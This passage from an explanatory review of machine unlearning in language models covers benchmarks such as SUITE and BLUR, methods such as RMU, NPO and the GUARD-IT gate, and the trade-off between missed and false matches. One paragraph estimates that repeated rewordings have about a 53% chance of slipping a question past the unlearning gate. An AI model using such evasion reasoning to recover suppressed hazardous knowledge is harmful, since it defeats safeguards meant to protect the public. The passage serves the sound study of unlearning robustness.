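The form of a question strongly affected results for gradient difference but hardly affected those for RMU. With all six methods, the model lost most or all of the other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. General-knowledge scores would not have shown this loss, since they stayed within two points of the original model's for five of the six methods.

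Training on SUITE greatly reduced the problem for JensUn++. It then answered 36% of the questions about the shuttle correctly, and no facts about the disaster could be recovered. Removing the shared-word questions from the training set made little difference, perhaps because questions about the shuttle's other flights already contained "Challenger".

### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

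A single prompt can also ask about both something the model should forget and something it should keep. Hu and colleagues created such prompts for BLUR by joining a forget question to a retain question. One asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. A model that has forgotten only Harry Potter should still answer the second part.

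Hu and colleagues found that unlearned models gave much less of the retained information when a prompt combined a forget question with a retain question than when it contained only the retain question. They also found that gradient ascent often matched or outperformed newer methods on BLUR.

Another test used multiple-choice questions on ordinary subjects, with wrong options replaced by terms common in the forget set. In one algebra question, a biology term replaced a number. The correct answer was still available, and the new option was obviously wrong, but some unlearned models began to answer at random or incorrectly.

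Some questions don't clearly belong in either set. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient is a toxin that could be used as a weapon. A doctor needs an answer, so a method that reacted to the substance's name would be too broad. This kind of overlap may also have contributed to the fall in Zephyr's virology score after RMU.

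Unlearning may damage a model's handling of names more than its handling of ordinary words. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* reports that gradient ascent raised Llama 3.1 8B's average loss by 0.0093 on proper nouns and 0.0040 on common nouns. Mistral showed the same pattern. Both increases are small, and the test covered words in the answers, not the names of the targets.

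The Challenger tests give the best evidence here about namesakes, because the shuttle shares its name with a car and an ocean trench, but they do not cover two people with the same name. ROCR could have particular trouble with such people because it acts in an early layer, where the model may not yet have used much of the context that distinguishes one Stephen King from another.

### Missed matches and false matches

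An unlearned model or a gate has much the same problem as software that links records, because it should react to every reference to the target and to nothing else. If it misses a reference, the forgotten fact stays available under that name or wording, while a false match spoils an answer about a namesake, a related subject or an ordinary use of the same word.

In GUARD-IT, the threshold τ controls the balance between forgetting and retaining knowledge. At 0.3 or below, the gate opened for many questions about authors the model should have remembered, and its answers to them got worse. At 0.5 or above, those answers did not suffer, but the gate missed more questions near the boundary about material the model should have forgotten.

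The balance also depends on how often people ask about the target. In the ten-author test, GUARD-IT's gate opened for 86% of forget questions and about 1% of the others. At those rates, if 100 of every 100,000 questions concerned the target, the gate would open for 86 of them and about 999 others. Only about 8% of the questions it acted on would then concern the target. The real share of false matches would probably be lower, because ordinary web text fell well below the threshold.

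Missed matches matter more when a user can try again. If the gate catches 86% of rewordings, the chance that at least one of five independent rewordings gets past it would be 1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53%.

Methods that change a model's parameters have no threshold to adjust afterwards, but the strength of training has a similar effect. In one set of SUITE runs, quadrupling NPO's learning rate cut the share of recoverable facts from 44% to 4%. Correct answers to retain questions also fell, from 34.6% to 29.4%, and the quality of the model's writing fell sharply. A judge comparing its replies with the original model's scored it 9.4%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

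Better training questions can reduce both kinds of error at once. Used with gradient difference, SUITE cut the share of recoverable facts from 16% to 4% and nearly doubled the share of retain questions answered correctly. A similar training set for a person would use their aliases and descriptions in the forget questions and include namesakes, relatives and colleagues in the retain questions.
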